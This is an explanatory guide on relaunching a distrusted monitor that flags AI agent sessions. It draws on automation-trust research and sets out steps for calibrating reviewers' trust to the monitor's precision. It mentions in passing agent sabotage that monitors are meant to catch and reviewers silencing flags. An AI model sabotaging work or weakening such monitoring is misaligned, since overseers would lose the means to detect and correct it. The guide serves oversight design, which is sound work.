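Letting people adjust a system might also make them more willing to use it. In experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 17 military aviators on a simulated flying task with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The laboratory suggests that designs that support operators' autonomy may help people rely on automation to the right degree, but its experiment didn't compare adjustable automation with fixed automation.

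Letting reviewers adjust a monitor is riskier than letting people adjust a forecast. If reviewers could raise the monitor's threshold whenever they were busy, they might silence flags for sabotage without anyone noticing. A deployer could instead let them sort the queue and propose exemptions for harmless behaviour, such as agents deleting their own temporary files. Someone else should approve each exemption and check that it doesn't remove true flags.

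### The risk of trust the monitor hasn't earned

Explaining a monitor's mistakes can restore trust even when the monitor doesn't deserve it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their use of it, even when the aid didn't deserve that trust.

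Explanations don't always raise trust. In Breznitz's shock experiments, telling people why he had cancelled a threatened shock didn't make them take the next threat more seriously. But Dzindolet and colleagues' result means that a deployer can't treat higher trust as proof that the monitor has improved. An explanation such as "the old version couldn't see which passwords the agent had permission to use" may reassure reviewers even if the new version often can't see those permissions either.

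Trusting a monitor more than it deserves can also change how reviewers judge an unclear transcript, since they reasonably need less evidence to accept a flag from a monitor with a better record. A reviewer who believes that 80% of flags are true, when only half are, may escalate a session that is probably harmless.

A deployer should aim for trust that matches the monitor's precision. If a monitor has 50% precision, reviewers should open its flags even though they expect about half to be false. The deployer can ask reviewers what share of flags they expect to be true and compare their answers with the log. If their estimates rise from 5% to about 50%, their trust matches the monitor's precision, but if they rise to 80%, the relaunch has made reviewers trust the monitor too much.

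Publishing the monitor's error rate may help, but it doesn't guarantee that reviewers will trust the monitor the right amount. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, telling people how often a target recognition system raised false alarms increased their trust by about as much when the rate was high as when it was low. The systems were equally reliable overall, so equal trust may have been sensible, but it didn't reflect the extra time reviewers would waste on more frequent false alarms.

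### How to relaunch a distrusted monitor

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for relaunching a distrusted monitor. The following steps combine experimental results with inferences from them.

1. Find out why the old version's flags were false, fix the main causes, and run the new version in the background until its precision is clearly better. Check with staged problems that it still catches what the old version caught. Experiments support delaying a relaunch until the system works well, since trust rose with an aid that started at 70% reliability but not with one that started at 50%. The precision a monitor needs is unknown.

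2. Give the new version its own name and record, and keep the old record available. Separate names had some effect on trust in the smart-home experiment. The benefit of separate records is an inference from the arithmetic.

3. Have a named person explain what went wrong, what has changed and what share of flags will probably still be false. Repeat this in a line beside the first flags. Tests on robots and other automated systems support explanations, but the average effect is very small. The advice to put the message beside the flags rests on one experiment with a simulated robot.

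4. Require reviewers to open the first 20 flags, and give them enough time to do so. At fifteen minutes each, this takes five hours, which a team can share. If at least 5 of the 20 are true, the new version has passed. A version with 50% precision would fail this test less than 1% of the time, and one with 5% precision would pass it less than 1% of the time. This step is an inference from the finding that people who avoid a disappointing option don't learn when it improves.

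5. Publish every verdict from those 20 flags, including the false ones, and let reviewers propose exemptions. Experiments with forecasts suggest that some control makes people more willing to use an algorithm. Whether this works for monitors is unknown.

6. Stop requiring reviewers to open every flag, and watch whether they continue to do so. Use seeded cases, mixed with known false flags, to check what they escalate. Airports have tested seeded cases as a measure of screeners' performance, but not as a check on restored trust.

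7. Keep measuring precision, and tell reviewers promptly if it falls. This is also an inference, based on Holland and Neyedli's finding that people who started with a perfect aid went on trusting it as it got worse. If the new version fails the test in step 4 or later becomes much less precise, withdraw it from the main inbox and assign someone to read a sample of its flags while the developers work on it.
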